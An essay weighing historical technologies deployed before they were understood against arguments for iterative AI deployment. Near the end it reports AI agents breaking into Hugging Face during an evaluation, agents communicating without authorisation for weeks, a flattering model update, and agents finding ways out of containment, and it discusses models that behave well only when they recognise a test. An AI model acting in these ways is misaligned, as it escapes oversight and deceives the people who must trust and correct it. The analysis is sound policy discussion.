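People who cite the bomb, social media and mortgage securities chose them knowing how they had turned out. Many other technologies went into wide use before anyone could explain them, and most never come up in arguments about AI because they did little harm. To judge how often haste ends badly, we need to look at the hasty deployments that went well as well as these disasters, and at the cases where people understood a technology and it did harm anyway.

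### Cases that people leave out

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Physicists did not settle the laws of thermodynamics, which explain how such engines turn heat into work, until about 1850, when steam already powered mills, ships and railways. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and scientists still disagree about how anaesthetics make people unconscious. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971.

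Thalidomide went much worse. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with missing or shortened limbs, before the company withdrew it in Germany in late 1961.

Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous when General Motors researchers found in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Workers died making the compound in 1924, and scientists warned a government conference about the exhaust the following year. Leaded petrol stayed on sale anyway, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than half of the Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children.

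Genetic engineering is the usual example of caution that worked. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with containment standards that were stricter for riskier experiments. By 1982 patients could use human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the technique.

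| | Serious harm | Little harm compared with the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood before wide use | Thalidomide | Steam engines, anaesthesia, aspirin |
| Main dangers known or studied before wide use | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA |

The table has examples in all four cells, so ignorance doesn't always lead to harm and knowledge doesn't always prevent it. The bomb belongs with leaded petrol, since its makers knew it would destroy a city. Mortgage securities belong with thalidomide. Social media moved from the top row towards the bottom one as Meta's researchers gathered evidence.

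Some of the successes look less clear once their harms are counted. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848, and Congress eventually passed inspection laws. A better understanding of thermodynamics would probably not have prevented the explosions, because the usual causes were weak metal, too little water and badly managed safety valves. Coal-fired engines also began adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere long before anyone worried about the climate. In 1980, after eight decades of aspirin sales, American researchers linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. A technology's place in the table can therefore change long after people come to consider it safe.

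The table also combines different kinds of understanding. Doctors didn't know how ether or thalidomide worked. But too much ether harms the patient within minutes, in front of the person giving it, while thalidomide's damage appeared months later, in the babies of women who had taken it. Tests on pregnant rabbits reproduced that damage soon after the drug was withdrawn, so researchers could have found it earlier. They might still have missed it if they had tested only rats, which are much less sensitive. Scientists did not identify the protein behind the damage until 2010. By then, knowing the drug's effects had been enough for doctors to start prescribing it again, for a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer, under strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women.

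The recombinant DNA example has a different weakness. The precautions may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been much danger. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. This suggests that some of the precautions were unnecessary, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

### What a record of success can show

The table can't show how much riskier it is to deploy a technology without understanding it, because somebody picked the examples. Suppose people deployed 100 technologies they didn't understand and 100 they did, and 10 of the first group and 2 of the second did serious harm. Harm would be five times as likely without understanding. Now suppose they had deployed 1,000 technologies they didn't understand, and the same 10 did harm. The list of disasters would be the same, but the risk without understanding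 would be 1%, half the 2% risk with it. Nobody has a complete list of technologies, so we can't tell which scenario is closer to reality.

This objection weakens the warning, but it doesn't establish that AI is safe. A record of success is poor evidence about harms that are rare and very large. Suppose 100 powerful technologies came into use and each had a 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them without one would be:

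0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, a record of 100 technologies without a catastrophe rules out only an average risk above about 3% per technology. A 3% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Even if the other 99 technologies each saved a million lives, they would not make up for one that killed everyone. The record could also never include such a catastrophe, because no one would survive to add it.

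This means that people who think AI's risk is tiny need some reason besides the fact that earlier technologies turned out well. It isn't evidence that the risk is as high as 3%.

### Choosing a comparison

The same selection problem affects other comparisons for AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, once repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you when it grows up. She could as easily have compared it with raising a golden retriever. The chimpanzee fairly illustrates that careful training might fail, but it isn't evidence that training probably will fail, because the conclusion depends on which animal is chosen.

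Critics of such analogies accept them as a way to explain an unfamiliar idea or convey what someone expects. But they say anyone who uses an analogy as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including the reassuring ones, and work out how often the bad outcome occurs. They would prefer that people argue directly from detailed facts about AI systems.

That is good advice where the facts exist, but nobody has facts about systems that don't exist yet. Even someone who extrapolates current trends assumes that the future will resemble the last few years. Some people who defend analogies make the more practical suggestion of presenting each one with a plausible rival and explaining why the rival fits less well.

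The choice of comparison strongly affects which problems people notice. Besides nuclear fission, people often compare AI with aliens, the brain, the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, to which AI would add another layer), climate change, electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Engineers understood electric current when they wired cities, so comparing AI with electricity leaves out the worry that people don't understand AI. The Industrial Revolution draws attention to wages, which stagnated for roughly its first fifty years while the owners of capital prospered. Climate change raises the problem of global cooperation, but climate scientists agree far more about its causes than AI researchers do about AI's risks. Using several comparisons makes people less likely to overlook a problem, but it doesn't show which problem is most likely.

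James Miller argues for collecting many more cases. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay, he points out that nobody has built a superintelligence, so warnings about one are easy to dismiss as fearmongering. He describes thirteen ways it could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. He illustrates how a more capable agent can take control with Pizarro, who conquered the Inca Empire with a few hundred men, and the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. He also cites Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within five days after its board fired him in 2023.

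Miller's catalogue is good evidence that a small group can take over a large society. But it can't show how likely this is, because he chose cases in which it happened. In 1528 another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four are known to have survived. Miller also says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI. Now that a model can quickly find precedents for almost any claim, a long list of them is weaker evidence that a pattern is common.

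### The case for learning from use

Even a perfect sample would leave open whether people could have understood these technologies any sooner. Doctors could have learned some of what they know about anaesthetics only from patients. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions of a technology to learn from their use. In 2019 it released an early language model, GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months, so it could look for misuse before releasing the larger ones. It argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that no company can predict in the laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so it has to learn from real use. OpenAI has also argued that gradual releases give governments and the public time to adapt, whereas they would have little time if a company developed a very powerful model in secret.

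The policy also suits a company that earns money from releases, but the general argument is older than OpenAI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until someone has shown it will do no harm. He thought this would make people less safe, because they discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Blocking a new technology also preserves any dangers it would have removed. He compared the trade-off to jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but can lower it overall.

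Wildavsky accepted that people should prevent dangers they can predict well. For unknown dangers he preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with harm and recover from it. His argument is strong against a rule that would hold AI back until someone fully understands it, but weaker against a rule that only requires a particular test, because people could still learn from using AI afterwards.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time to learn from experience with AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like electricity. A better model has little effect on the economy until companies build products with it, people adopt those products and organisations change how they work. Electricity did not clearly raise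 productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because companies could not safely expand road testing quickly.

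Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the illness. Using the tool revealed the fault, as Wildavsky would expect. But an independent trial in a few hospitals could have revealed it before the tool reached the rest.

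Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media is a harder case, because harm is difficult to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. They also accept that AI could be adopted too quickly for regulators to respond in time, but by April 2025 they had seen no examples of such rapid adoption in high-stakes tasks. They cite a survey from August 2024, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

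A more serious problem is that slow adoption by customers does not protect against accidents inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation, and no customer had to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, not development.

### What changed in 2026

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified which risks slow adoption can reduce. Slow adoption supports their prediction that AI will change the labour market gradually. It does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to reorganise before they use a model, for example to break into a company. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much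 society invests in resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of the internet. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better software updates and rewards for reporting security flaws, not by restricting access to computers. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they concede that this was not painless, since for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either, and they worry about poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. But they argue that restricting access gains little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

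By November the two had moved somewhat closer to the people who want caution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still think that how fast people and organisations can change matters more than progress in AI itself, and that society should rely mainly on resilience.

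Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI finds promising drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years. They would ask whether researchers can make the trials faster, rather than conclude, as some people do, that AI's benefits will be slow to arrive. For AI itself, the same approach would mean finding quicker ways to study new models, so that understanding them before deployment causes less delay.

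### When people can learn from mistakes

Learning from use doesn't work equally well for every technology. The philosopher Robert Goodin, arguing against nuclear power in 1980, accepted trial and error only where mistakes would be small and people could recognise and correct them immediately. Wildavsky thought this standard too strict, because people can't know in advance how bad an unknown mistake will be. Goodin's standard is still useful for judging which technologies suit iterative deployment. People need to be able to notice mistakes in time and reverse them, and the damage needs to be limited.

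| | Were mistakes visible in time? | Was the damage limited? | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Blast, yes; cancers and climate effects, no | No | No |
| Social media | Often not | For most users, but not all | The product, yes; users' habits and injuries, less so |
| Mortgage securities | Not while house prices were rising | No | Only partly, through government rescues |
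| AI | Depends on the use | So far, mostly | Yes for a withdrawn model; no for a published one |

The faster use of a technology grows, the sooner people need to notice a mistake. Suppose a product causes a harm that takes two years to appear. If use doubles every six months, the product will have 16 times as many users by the time anyone notices. If use doubles every four years, it will have only 1.4 times as many. Slow adoption therefore helps most with delayed harms, which tests before release are also most likely to miss.

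Nuclear weapons fail all three conditions, except that the blast is immediately visible. Governments did learn from close calls. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly. But nobody could learn about nuclear winter from experience without fighting a nuclear war. Scientists found the danger by calculation, and could probably have looked for it much earlier.

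Social media was easier to correct, because Facebook could change its feed whenever it wanted. But the effects were hard to measure, and the company with the best evidence did not publish it. Even visible, reversible mistakes continue if nobody with the power to correct them has a reason to. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after people knew that lead was poisonous.

Experience with mortgage securities was misleading because each year of rising house prices seemed to confirm the ratings. Waiting to learn more from their use would have made investors more confident and the eventual losses larger.

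AI meets the conditions in some uses and not in others. OpenAI quickly withdrew its update that flattered users, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. But its agents kept communicating without authorisation for weeks after some staff had noticed signs of it.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations won't trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be taken out of service for repair. This gradual approach works if the AI's faults show up while the stakes are low. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test might pass every stage and fail only when it has real power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, though researchers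 can still explain only part of what they find there.

The biologists at Asilomar faced a similar difficulty, since they couldn't tell which experiments were dangerous without doing some of them. They decided to limit the damage a mistake could do. For some experiments, they required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI companies could similarly start new agents in small numbers, on networks that staff can disconnect, and let outsiders check the records before expanding their use. They could do this before anyone can explain the model, but only if the containment holds. Unlike the bacteria, agents can search for a way out, and when OpenAI had its agents do so, they found several.
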